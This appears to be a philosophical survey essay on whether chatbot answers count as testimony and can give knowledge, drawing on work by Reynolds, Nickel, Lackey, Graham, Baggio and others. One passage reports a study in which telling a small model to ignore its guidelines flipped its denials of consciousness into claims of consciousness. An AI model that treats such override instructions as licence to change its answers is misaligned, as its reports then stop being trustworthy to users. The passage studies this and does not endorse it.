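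But it isn't clear that an asserter has to mind losing credibility. Williams and Bayne note that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can surely still assert that his brother shot him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he belongs to a practice whose members normally have something to lose, and that toddlers are only beginning to join it. That may save the definition, but it doesn't show that the woman with two medicines should care about it. A pharmacist's fear for her reputation matters to her customers mainly because it makes her careful, and the thermometer with the button also becomes more accurate when people complain, though it has nothing to fear.

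### Reputation and follow-up questions

Reputation is also central to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the forum user TsviBT. TsviBT is mainly annoyed by people who publish a language model's text as if someone had written it, and argues that readers care about the thinking behind words and that, as of 2025, a model's text has none.

According to the essay, a person who asserts something must do two things. She must stake some reputation on the claim, so that others can credit her when she is right and discount her when she is wrong. They may do this separately for different subjects, since someone who is good at mathematics may be hopeless with people. She must also stay open to questions, so that listeners can ask for examples and definitions, find out what she is unsure of, and trace her claim to its origin. If Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that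 Alice is a cheat, but both heard it from Eve, there is only one witness against Alice, and listeners have to ask questions to discover this. TsviBT complains that a model's text consists of unsourced summaries of what most people seem to think, and that no thinker behind it will run experiments, notice contradictions or correct the text later.

Parts of this are no longer true of many systems. Reynolds gives the example of a model that writes a function, runs it and revises it in response to the error message. A previously unnoticed mistake then changes what the system produces, which Reynolds calls live answerability. A model without such tools has at most derivative answerability, because its training texts contain the results of corrections people made. Search is another route to live answerability. A chatbot that links to two web pages also lets the woman check whether both copied the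 same leaflet, which is what one wants to know about Carol and Bob.

Memory across conversations helps less. It may let a chatbot connect today's question with the blood-pressure tablets the woman mentioned in March, but it will normally lead the chatbot to revisit an answer only if something prompts it to. A pharmacist who realises in the evening that she gave bad advice can telephone. Follow-up questions are also of limited use if the replies come from the same process as the first answer. Reynolds requires a check to be sufficiently independent of what it checks, and looking something up is more likely to meet this standard than asking "Are you sure?"

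People can track how accurately a named version of a chatbot answers a stated class of questions, so TsviBT is wrong if the point is that the public has nothing to track. But having a track record isn't the same as staking a reputation, since people can also track the accuracy of a weather vane, which stakes nothing. TsviBT is right that chatbots don't stake their reputations, at least if staking requires having something to lose.

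The essay has a fallback argument that none of these improvements affects. TsviBT writes that even if language models had minds, their output would not be *your* testimony when you publish it under your name. This seems plainly correct, unless you have checked the text and are prepared to defend it. But the woman who types her question into a chatbot knows that no human wrote the reply, so she isn't deceived by this kind of pretence.

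### Bullshit

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses the view that chatbot text is bullshit, which it attributes to Hicks, Humphries and Slater among others. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars, who have to keep track of the truth because they want to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it makes the right impression. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that this describes ChatGPT, because it produces text that looks like human writing with no concern for truth. On their view, its false outputs are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations, and its true outputs are bullshit too, because they are produced with the same indifference to truth.

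The diagnosis fits a model that has only been through its first stage of training better than one that developers have since rewarded for correct answers. It is also odd to accuse a chatbot of not caring about the truth. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. We blame human bullshitters because they could care about the truth but only pretend to. If chatbots can't care about anything, calling them indifferent is as metaphorical as calling their mistakes hallucinations.

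Reynolds offers a better explanation of what goes wrong. A laboratory may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" from a calibrated test, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A language model working from text alone may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in such reports. The lead in the sample cannot affect the model's answer, and a more conscientious attitude wouldn't change that. This account also predicts which remedies will work. Searching should help with questions that existing records can answer, and whether two drugs are known to interact is mostly such a question. Measuring tools should help with questions about a particular patient, such as how well her kidneys are working, which published guidelines can't answer.

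### Make-believe

A bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense at least says something meaningful, but according to Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, nearly every major theory of how words get their meanings implies that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. Yet people plainly learn things from them. Mallory proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can talk. The outputs mean something within the game, and users then carry some of the game's claims over into daily life.

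People often use pretence to convey facts. If someone says that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot, her listeners imagine Italy as a boot to learn where the town is. Philosophers call this prop-oriented make-believe, because its purpose is to learn about the prop, in this case Italy. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments for similar reasons.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arrives at the idea that chats are make-believe by asking what a language model is a model *of*. A user's intentions alone can't settle what a thing represents. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Many philosophers therefore appeal instead to norms of appropriate use. Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" pieces of language rather than representing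 the world directly. Their makers construct this class by filtering the training texts and tuning the results. If a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for an English word, not a type of astronomical object. Part of his evidence is that models process text in fragments. Some split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for anything in the world. On this view, a chat is a made-up example of appropriate conversation, but its text can become real speech when a person adopts it, for instance by sending it as an email.

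Ruyant may be right about what the makers build, but norms of use can change. If companies offer chatbots as sources of information and millions of people use them that way, asking them about the world may become an appropriate use. Reynolds adds that Ruyant limits his conclusion to systems that aren't trained on direct inputs from the world. Reynolds also says that the same words can be correct in the game but false about the world, which is what the woman needs to know about.

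Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's fictionalism makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator too shallow. On his account, the chatbot is merely a better prop, but they think it is closer to being a speaker in substance as well as in appearance. A more practical problem is that fictionalism gives users no way to tell which of the chatbot's claims to believe outside the pretence. Picturing Italy as a boot is useful because Italy really has that shape. Similarly, believing a chatbot that says two medicines can be taken together is reasonable only if its claims about medicines tend to be true.

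*Chatbot apologies* argues that make-believe can be useful with assertions but fails with apologies. If the chatbot later writes "I'm sorry, you shouldn't combine them after all", the woman can check the second half, which is a claim about the world. Pretending that the apology is sincere only directs her attention to a fantasy about the chatbot.

### Full speakers and partial ones

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject all of this caution and hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and add assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. For example, answering a question requires understanding it, and understanding involves having beliefs and other attitudes. They argue that, given these assumptions, anyone who accepts the observations must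 also accept that ChatGPT has the full set of mental capacities.

They also reject two popular replies. Calling ChatGPT "just" a program that predicts words doesn't rule out that it is also something more, and the chatbot's silly mistakes don't show that it lacks a capacity altogether, since people make them too.

Peter Graham examined this case in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). In his abstract, he credits Cappelen and Dever with a prima facie case and an argument but endorses neither. Another speaker, Yunlong Cao, argued that because experts can in principle check any algorithm step by step, the algorithm best explains a computer's output and mental explanations are unnecessary. Cappelen and Dever can reply that this is another version of the "just a program" objection, and that a complete account of the pharmacist's neurons wouldn't show that she has no beliefs.

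The observations are the weakest part of Cappelen and Dever's argument. A fictionalist agrees that it is *as if* ChatGPT answers questions, but denies that it literally does. Describing what happens on the screen as answering already assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. Other critics deny that the package is complete. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, and therefore can't perform speech acts.

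Williams and Bayne think such objections show at most that chatbots have the relevant capacities only in part. They call chatbots proto-asserters, like toddlers, though toddlers and chatbots lack different things. Some of their evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Having such patterns is at least somewhat like having beliefs. Williams and Bayne also cite studies that found the models of 2023 and 2024 brittle at reasoning about other minds, but they note that adults in conversation often rely on crude shortcuts too.

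Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees, since asserting, like promising or betting, seems to be something one either does or doesn't do. That is convincing for bets, where money changes hands, but less so for a child who is learning to talk. The comparison between chatbots and children fails for a different reason. A toddler who calls a rhinoceros a "dino" also talks like a toddler, so adults know how much weight to give her words. The chatbot's sentence about the two medicines is as fluent as the pharmacist's, whatever its grasp of the subject, so listeners can't judge from its fluency how much weight to give it.

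## Whose word is an AI's answer?

If a pharmacist tells the woman with two medicines that she can take them together, she has the pharmacist's word for it. A chatbot's answer has many contributors, and it isn't obvious that any of them is telling her anything. Even if Sparrow and Flenady are right that machines can't assert, we can still ask whose word she has, because people can tell each other things through machines, as an airline does with a departures board.

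The contributors to the answer include the people who wrote the training text, the raters, those who wrote the rules for a good answer, the company that deploys the system and, if the system searches, whoever wrote the pages it retrieves. The woman also contributed by choosing the words of the question.

Most of these people aren't the ones telling her. A rater once compared two answers about antibiotics and preferred one, perhaps without knowing any pharmacology. A written rule such as "suggest a doctor if the user is pregnant" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. And the woman herself doesn't know the answer.

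The person who wrote a retrieved page is a better candidate, at least if the chatbot quotes the page exactly. Without such a page, four candidates remain: the company, the people who wrote the training text (taken together), the machine, and a group that includes both people and the machine.

### The company

Nine years before ChatGPT appeared, Nickel (2013) asked in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* whose speech a machine's sentences are. He was writing about programs that turn data into sentences, such as one that gives doctors a morning update on a baby in intensive care. His answer separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content. Asserting that the prince is wearing a wig and asking whether he is have the same content but different force.

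Nickel thinks the content of an answer can come from the machine. Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever considered and that can't be traced to any engineer or company. A thermometer is different, because a designer who knows the temperature can predict the reading. Nickel also excludes programs that translate or summarise, since they only pass on messages that people have already composed. By this standard, a chatbot that condenses a health service's page is mostly a medium, while one that composes its own answer is partly an author.

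Like Sparrow and Flenady, Nickel denies that a machine can be responsible for an assertion, so the assertion's force can't come from the machine. He suggests treating the machine as a proxy. Suppose Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and lets her choose the brand. Lisa chooses her own words in the shop, but if anyone asks why she bought the flour, Bart has to answer. In the same way, law or convention can make the person or company that deploys a machine responsible for its speech. Without such a law or convention, nobody may be responsible for it.

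One objection is that no one at the company foresaw the sentence about the two medicines, and probably no one there has any belief about them. But Bart didn't foresee the brand of flour either. Nickel imagines an airline whose ticketing program overlooks a price rise. The airline then claims that the sales aren't binding because they don't reflect its intentions. Nickel thinks this claim confuses the issue, which seems right, since the airline chose to sell tickets by machine.

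The better objection is that Lisa had a narrow task, while a general chatbot answers questions about nearly everything. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that chatbots continuously generate speech that their developers would likely disagree with, although developers train them to favour some content and inhibit other content. If a company would disown much of what its chatbot produces, it is hard to believe that the company has vouched for each sentence.

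*The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes a lawsuit against the provider of a companion chatbot, brought by the family of a teenager who had taken his own life. The provider claimed that the model's outputs were protected speech. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a company can also appeal to the *user's* right to receive speech, which lets a court avoid deciding who is speaking. But it is unclear how a user can receive speech if nobody is speaking.

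Proxy speech gives the woman someone to question and complain to, and it gives the company a reason to be careful. But attributing the sentence to the company doesn't give the company any knowledge of pharmacology. Nickel allows that people may acquire knowledge from a machine's assertions even though the machine can't take responsibility for them, so he is addressing who is responsible for the answer, while the woman mainly wants to know whether it is true.

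### The people who wrote the training text

Perhaps the chatbot is passing on what experts think. At UC Irvine's conference on the epistemology of AI, the philosopher Edward Mark argued that language models can, at least in theory, reliably produce indirect reports of what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. On this model, the woman should read the chatbot's sentence as "A pharmacist would say that you can take these two together." She is justified in believing what it states if four conditions hold:

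1. The speaker is an authority on the subject.
2. There is an utterance in which the speaker asserts the claim.
3. The language model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The woman justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

This view is attractive because it explains how someone could learn about medicines from a machine that has no beliefs about them, much as one can learn from a messenger who doesn't understand the message. It also means there is a human being for her to believe.

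The second condition raises a problem. If somebody must actually have made the utterance, the model works for a common pair of drugs that many pharmacists have written about, but not for a pair that nobody has discussed, even if the chatbot correctly combines what people have written about each drug. If a hypothetical utterance is enough, the model covers that pair too, but then no pharmacist has told the woman anything. And to predict reliably what a good pharmacist would say about a new pair, the chatbot has to get the pharmacology about as right as the pharmacist would, so appealing to an imaginary pharmacist adds very little.

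It is also hard to know whom the chatbot is reporting. Its training text includes writing by pharmacists, worried patients and people who sell supplements. An ordinary indirect report usually names its source ("my pharmacist says it's fine"), so a listener can consider how much the source knows. The chatbot's sentence names no source, which makes the fourth condition hard to meet, because the woman needs grounds for thinking both that the model reports reliably and that it is reporting an expert.

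Reynolds makes the weaker claim that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing" from its corpus, the body of text used to train it. The people who wrote the leaflets vouched for them to their readers. Training passes on patterns in their writing but not their responsibility, and they never vouched for the new sentence.

What Reynolds calls derivative answerability therefore requires both that an AI's answers derive from testimony and that people's corrections survive the selection of texts and the training. A rewritten guideline improves a chatbot's answers only if enough of the training text reflects the new version.

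Reynolds also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, such as who made a claim, its exact wording and the exceptions attached to it. A chatbot could then be competent on a well-documented subject and still invent the title of an article about it. This creates a difficulty for the indirect-report model. If a chatbot retains what experts generally think but not which expert thought it, it is at best reporting a consensus rather than what a particular speaker said.

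A program trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which raises a further problem for treating the corpus as the teller. Reynolds treats this as the strongest case of inherited structure, but warns that the result may not extend far, because in Othello the moves completely determine the position. Even so, nobody had described those positions to the program. If a language model can likewise work out facts about medicines that no author stated, then some of its correct answers aren't any author's word.

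### The machine, or a group

The last section gave reasons to doubt that current chatbots assert anything in their own right. Describing them as agents doesn't settle that question. Marchal and colleagues call language models "epistemic agents", meaning entities that can autonomously pursue epistemic goals and actively shape the shared knowledge environment. A chatbot that searches, finds two conflicting pages and searches again fits this description fairly well. But a system can try to find something out without being responsible for the result, so fitting the definition doesn't make the answer the system's word. Freiman likewise treats the AI as the source of AI-testimony but leaves responsibility spread over the many people and organisations behind it.

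The number of people involved suggests that the teller might be a group. A group can say things that no member would. For example, a committee may publish a compromise figure that none of its members believes. The figure is still the committee's word, because the members accepted a procedure for agreeing on one and the committee can defend or withdraw it. So a chatbot's sentence could have a teller even though no individual believes it.

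The contributors to a general chatbot aren't much like a committee. Someone who complained about her blood-pressure tablets on a forum in 2011 didn't join a group, and she has no say in what the chatbot produces. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes mapping the people, models and texts behind a piece of writing as a network. Such a map would help to show where a sentence came from, but it wouldn't make the people on it a group that vouches for the sentence.

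Suppose a hospital's pharmacists use a language model to draft answers, check the drafts against a reference work, and publish the ones they approve under the hospital's name. The published answers are the hospital's testimony, even if the model wrote every word.

### Different models for different products

At the same UC Irvine conference, John Greco compared four models of how generative AI might produce or pass on knowledge. The AI could be an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent, or part of a group agent. He suggested that pluralism might be the best option, with different models for different technologies.

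The views of AI as an instrument and as an agent are familiar from the debate over whether AI output is testimony. On the extended agent view, the machine becomes part of the user's own thinking. For example, a man with a failing memory might write everything in a notebook and consult it as readily as other people consult their memories. When he looks up an address, it would be odd to say that the notebook told him something, because he is using it to remember.

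The instrument model fits best when a language model has no search and no instructions from a company, though a chatbot is hard to calibrate. Nobody has adopted the chatbot's sentence about the two medicines, so there is no group to attribute the sentence to, and a woman who consults the chatbot once a year hasn't made it part of her mind.

An assistant that searches the web is a more complicated case, because the writer of the page it quotes is telling the user something, while the choice of that page looks more like the work of an agent. If she uses the assistant all day, opens its links and knows its weak spots, the extended-agent model also becomes plausible. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) argues that coupling a person with a language model can go beyond extending her agency and come closer to producing her intentions. Something like this would happen if the assistant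 suggested a question about side effects and she took it up as her own. The more an assistant gives its user new questions, which a notebook doesn't do, the harder it is to treat it as a neutral part of her thinking.

A pharmacy chain's service bot best fits the case of Bart and Lisa. If the chain supplies the opening hours and the bot writes "The shop opens at nine", that is the chain's word, as much as a sign on the door would be. The chain also helps make it true by sending someone to unlock the door. But if the same bot adds that the two medicines are safe together, and nobody at the chain has approved any answer of that kind, the chain's word on the opening hours doesn't extend to that claim. So pluralism probably has to go further than Greco suggests, because the right model can change from one sentence to the next within a single product.

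### When the chatbot describes itself

Sentences such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" are a useful test of whose word an AI's answer is, because the people who wrote the training text weren't authorities on this machine. *Chatbot apologies* attributes chatbots' use of "I" to the large amount of first-person language in their training text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found a more specific cause.

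She studied two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had released copies saved at many points in training. She gave these copies the same forty test items and counted phrases in their training texts. The words "as an AI language model" didn't occur in Pythia's 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They occurred about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large collection that approximates the text from OLMo 2's first stage of training, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of sample conversations that OLMo 2's developers chose for the next stage.

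The models' behaviour changed at the same point. After its first stage of training, the OLMo 2 model gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". It gave "access" the highest probability, because people often write that they don't have access to something. After the model was trained on the sample conversations, the probability of "feelings" was about 25%. Training on preferred answers then reduced how often the model claimed an inner life when asked directly, from 25.2% to 12.4%.

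The denial is more like the developer's word than the sentence about the medicines is, because people selected the conversations that contain it, even if they didn't read every one. But if the denial is the developer's testimony, the developer was in no position to know whether it was true, because nobody there could look inside the model and see whether it had feelings.

Šekrst gives two conditions for an AI's first-person report of its own state to be evidence that it is in that state. The reference condition requires that "I" refer to the system that produced the sentence. The causation condition requires that the reported state help cause the report. An old tape of even an honest speaker saying that it is raining is no evidence about today's weather, because today's weather did not help cause the recording.

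Models that had been through only the first stage failed the reference condition. When they wrote in the first person as an AI, they were mostly continuing a story about a chatbot. Šekrst doesn't claim that "I" fails to refer in the finished OLMo 2 model, but its answers varied with the user's wording. When asked "Are you conscious?", the model produced a denial in 23 of 25 runs, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it produced a claim to be conscious in 19 of 25. When she asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong.

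Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown the causation condition to be met. The training data fully explains the model's denials that it has feelings, and no known part of that explanation depends on whether it has them. The same is true of affirmations, so a chatbot's claim to be afraid of being switched off is no better as evidence. She does not claim to have refuted the condition. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states.

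The sentence about the two medicines has a much stronger causal connection to the facts it describes. If the combination had caused bleeding in patients, doctors would have written different things about it, and the chatbot would probably have produced a different answer. The tape is also less of a problem here, because an old recording about a drug interaction can still be informative if the interaction hasn't changed. This also weakens Petruzella's charge that people are inconsistent if they rely on chatbots for facts but dismiss what chatbots output about themselves. The two kinds of output have different causes, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

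Her largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, much smaller than the systems most people use, so her results may not extend to them. She also cites Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into larger models and checked whether their reports about themselves changed accordingly. In the best conditions they did about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives. So some machine self-reports may meet the causation condition, though these reports were about inserted concepts, not feelings.

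### Whose reliability to examine

If the answer is the company's word, the woman should ask what the company has committed to getting right, and whether it has a reason to mislead her. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. A company could do something similar with a chatbot that recommends medicines, and the chatbot's record on history questions wouldn't reveal it.

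If the chatbot is reporting experts, the experts must be reliable about this pair of medicines, and the model must report them faithfully. Suppose the experts are right 98% of the time and the model reports them faithfully 95% of the time. If these are independent, about 93% of its answers are both faithful and true (0.98 × 0.95). Better experts can't raise that figure above 95%. For a drug that came on the market last month, the training text may contain hardly any expert opinion to report.

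Someone who treats the chatbot as an instrument or an artificial agent can ignore the authors and look at how often this version answers this kind of question correctly. On the extended-agent model, the user has to examine herself as well, including whether she notices mistakes and opens the links. If the answer comes from a group, she should look at the group's procedure. A hospital whose pharmacists check every draft deserves more confidence than one whose pharmacists approve two hundred drafts an hour, even if both use the same language model.

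The woman can't easily find out which of these descriptions is correct, but she may be able to change which one applies. If she opens a link to the health service's page, for example, she relies on the chatbot only to have found the right page. She can't do this with "I don't have feelings", because anyone who wrote a page about whether the chatbot has feelings would face the same problem as the people who wrote the sample conversations.

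## Can a source that knows nothing give knowledge?

When a pharmacist tells a woman that she can take her two medicines together, the pharmacist normally knows this. It seems obvious that the woman learns it because the pharmacist already knew it. A chatbot may well know nothing. If people can get knowledge only from someone who has it, even a very accurate chatbot can't give them knowledge by telling them things.

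### The transmission principle

Philosophers call the idea that testimony passes on knowledge the transmission principle. It has two halves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states roughly as follows:

- A hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
- If the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no defeater, then the hearer comes to know it too.

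Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare the hearer to someone who has run up a tab at a bar. A friend with money can pay it for her, but a friend who is just as broke can't. Defenders of the principle also think that believing another person works like memory, in that nobody can know something merely by remembering it if she didn't know it before.

The first half of the principle seems to rule out AI as a source of testimonial knowledge:

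1. A hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge.
2. To know something, one must believe it.
3. A chatbot has no beliefs.
4. So nobody can gain knowledge from a chatbot's testimony.

The argument doesn't mention accuracy, so it applies equally to a chatbot that is always right and one that guesses. But its conclusion concerns only testimony. A thermometer has no beliefs either, and the father can still know from it that his temperature is 38.2°C. Someone who regards chatbots as instruments can accept every step of the argument and still hold that the woman knows she can combine her medicines.

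Cappelen and Dever would reject the third premise, and other philosophers have doubts about it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The groups were small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), and they were judging the models of 2024.

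The answer also depends on what "know" means. Fierro and colleagues questioned a small model from Meta, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs, an inconsistency many people probably share. The model didn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it did if knowledge requires only a justified true belief, because it could give correct reasons.

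### The schoolteacher and the liar

Jennifer Lackey rejects the first premise with examples about human beings. In the best known, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, a teacher called Stella is a creationist on faith. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and it is hard to deny that they now know this. Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

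A chatbot trained on good sources resembles Stella, since its output can depend on the evidence without depending on anything it believes. But Stella understands the evidence and chooses to follow it. Some philosophers therefore weaken the principle and require only that the speaker be *in a position* to know. Stella meets this condition, because only her faith stops her from knowing. It is much less clear that a system that can't believe anything does.

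Robert Audi objects to the example with a dilemma. He assumes that Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false. If the children rely on her alone, they are lucky that the school required something true, so they don't know it. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know it, but not purely from testimony. Graham replies that by this standard hardly anything children learn in class would be testimonial knowledge, although classrooms supply the most typical examples of it. Audi also seems to misdescribe Stella, who teaches what the evidence supports rather than whatever she is told to teach. His dilemma fits a chatbot better, because training can reward answers for reasons other than their truth.

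Lackey's other example is Bertha, the consistent liar. After a head injury, Bertha lies about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon can't repair the damage, so he secretly adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a pattern that matches her lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says it was a deer. Her false beliefs and her lies cancel out, so her reports are nearly always true, and Lackey holds that someone who trusts her can learn from her that there is a deer nearby.

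Bertha's story separates the reliability of a speaker's beliefs from the reliability of her words, which usually go together. The case is hypothetical, though, and it gives little reason for a reader who doubts that her hearers learn anything from her to think otherwise.

In a stranger example from Graham, Alan sees the blue sky over Malibu as yellow and believes it is yellow. Without realising it, he also uses the word "blue" to mean yellow. When he tells his friend Eddie by phone that there are "blue skies for miles", Eddie comes to believe that the sky is blue, and Graham thinks Eddie knows it. Yet Alan neither believes that the sky is blue nor has asserted it. If Graham is right, the woman could learn from chatbot outputs even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are correct that they are meaningless, as long as she wouldn't get this sentence unless it was true. Carter and Nickel note that on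 Graham's view even wind in the trees that happened to sound like speech could inform people under this condition.

The second half of the transmission principle has counterexamples too. Fred Dretske's George can always recognise a Médoc and knows that Médoc is a Bordeaux, but he thinks Chianti is one as well. After drinking a Médoc at a party, he tells a friend that he drank a Bordeaux, and he knows that he did. But he would have said the same after a glass of Chianti, so Dretske thinks the friend can't learn it from him. Graham and Bachman suggest that if a hearer needs something more than the speaker's knowledge, that extra condition may also make the speaker's knowledge unnecessary. A natural candidate is a dependable link between the speaker's words and the facts, which Bertha has and George lacks.

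That is close to Lackey's own conclusion. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* explains that, on the dominant view, we learn from a speaker's beliefs, and the words only express them. Lackey thinks we learn from the words themselves. In *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book of the same name, Zimmerman (2008) finds her case successful, but only for testimony that is reliable, couldn't easily have been false, and wouldn't have been given if it were false. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up may not meet those conditions.

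### Who knew it first?

Perhaps Stella's pupils are learning from the biologists who wrote her books. Paul Faulkner agrees that Stella doesn't know what she teaches, but he holds that she isn't the source of the children's knowledge either. On his weaker version of the principle, someone earlier in the chain must know, but the speaker needn't. Like the indirect-report model, this version suits a chatbot's answers about common pairs of drugs.

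Critics respond with chains of testimony in which nobody knew the fact being passed on. Graham imagines a creationist teacher, Mr. Jones, who finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out that the animal lived there millions of years ago and tells the children, though he doesn't believe it himself. Carter and Nickel worry that Mr. Jones isn't a practising scientist, so they replace him with experts. A devout physicist detects a particle whose existence would count strongly against a tenet of their religion. Two equally devout referees repeat the experiment and confirm the result, a journal publishes it, and Stella teaches it to her physics class. Her students seem to know that the particle exists, although nobody who detected it believes it does.

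Tyler Burge answers that knowledge can be spread over a chain, so that the chain as a whole has knowledge that no member has. This is one of the options that Hardwig left open for the physics paper with 99 authors. It would also cover a chatbot's answer about two drugs that nobody has discussed together, if pharmacologists know the relevant facts about each. Carter and Nickel worry that Burge is being dogmatic. Scientific instruments that report their readings in ordinary sentences can give people knowledge, and nobody insists that the instruments know anything, so they ask why we should insist on it for people. That seems fair. Still, Burge's view helps explain why the words are reliable in the first place, which Lackey's view leaves open. If chatbots are mostly right about common drugs, this is largely because many of the people who wrote about those drugs knew what they were talking about.

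Other defenders of the principle accept that the hearers in these stories gain knowledge but deny that it is *testimonial* knowledge. A hearer can treat a speaker's words as a sign of how things are, just as people can learn to predict the weather from the behaviour of animals. Graham and Lackey ask us to imagine two psychologically identical pupils, one with a teacher who believes in evolution and one with Stella. Both take their teacher at her word. If the first pupil relies on testimony, the second must too, because swapping the teachers changes nothing in the pupils. One can still reserve "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that came from someone who had it, but that makes the principle true only by definition.

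Even if this reply is right, the woman can still know. But if the chatbot's sentence is only a sign, she needs grounds for relying on it, as she would with an instrument.

### Getting out more than went in

The first half of the transmission principle belongs to a larger family of principles, which Baggio tests on AI in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*. A closure principle states, roughly, that people know what they competently deduce from what they already know. A counter-closure principle states that if someone knows a conclusion solely because she inferred it from a premise, she must have known the premise. On this view, neither inference nor testimony can produce knowledge that wasn't there at the start.

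Inference provides counterexamples, since people can sometimes gain knowledge from a premise they don't know. In the philosopher Ted Warfield's example, a man reads 2:58 on his expensive watch and concludes that he isn't late for his seven o'clock meeting. The time is actually 2:57, so he didn't know his premise, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Not every such inference gives knowledge, however. Suppose a student sees his classmate Nogot driving a Ford and infers that someone in the class owns one. Nogot doesn't own a Ford, but another classmate, Havit, does. The student's conclusion is therefore true, but he doesn't know it, because he has no idea that Havit owns a Ford.

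Baggio explains the difference this way: if each learned of his mistake, the man could fall back on "it's about 2:58", while the student would have nothing to fall back on. Small errors by a chatbot can be harmless for the same reason. If it outputs that a tablet takes 62 minutes to work and the truth is 60, the woman can still know that it will work before tomorrow.

For AI, Baggio invents HealthBot-X, a reliable medical system with no beliefs. Tom has had weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history. The system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors come to believe the diagnosis on the basis of the output and eventually confirm it. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as Stella's, so anyone who thinks that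 her pupils gain knowledge should think the same of the doctors. (Both stories stipulate that the source is reliable, which nobody can do for a real chatbot.)

The example is weaker because it includes a test. A doctor who orders a blood test because a program suggested a rare disease has a promising hypothesis, but most of us would say that she knows the diagnosis only when the result comes back. Baggio replies that the doctors probably wouldn't have thought of the test on their own, and that they had already gained a basic understanding from the system, which the test then improved. But an anonymous tip can lead a detective to the evidence without giving him any knowledge by itself. In a better example, the doctors would have good grounds for acting on the output without a test.

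Baggio uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to answer another possible objection, that such a system only passes on what people already knew. Scientists knew the physical principles of protein folding, but working out complex structures from them was beyond human capacities. This case is harder for Burge than that of the two drugs because, although he can still say that people supplied the supporting knowledge, no person took the step from that knowledge to a particular structure.

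Baggio also considers the objection that AI systems can't testify because nobody can hold them to a norm. He replies that a thing can meet or fail a norm without being aware of it. A heart can pump well or badly, though nobody blames it for pumping badly, and an AI system can perform its function well or badly too. This is true, but hearts don't testify, and neither do thermometers, which also have a function. So assessing an AI's outputs in this way doesn't settle whether they are testimony.

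### Can a chatbot help someone understand?

Knowing that two medicines are compatible is different from understanding *why* they are. Someone who understands why can see what would change the answer, such as a third drug or failing kidneys. Baggio formulates a counter-closure principle for understanding too, on which a hearer can come to understand something solely through testimony only if the speaker understands it.

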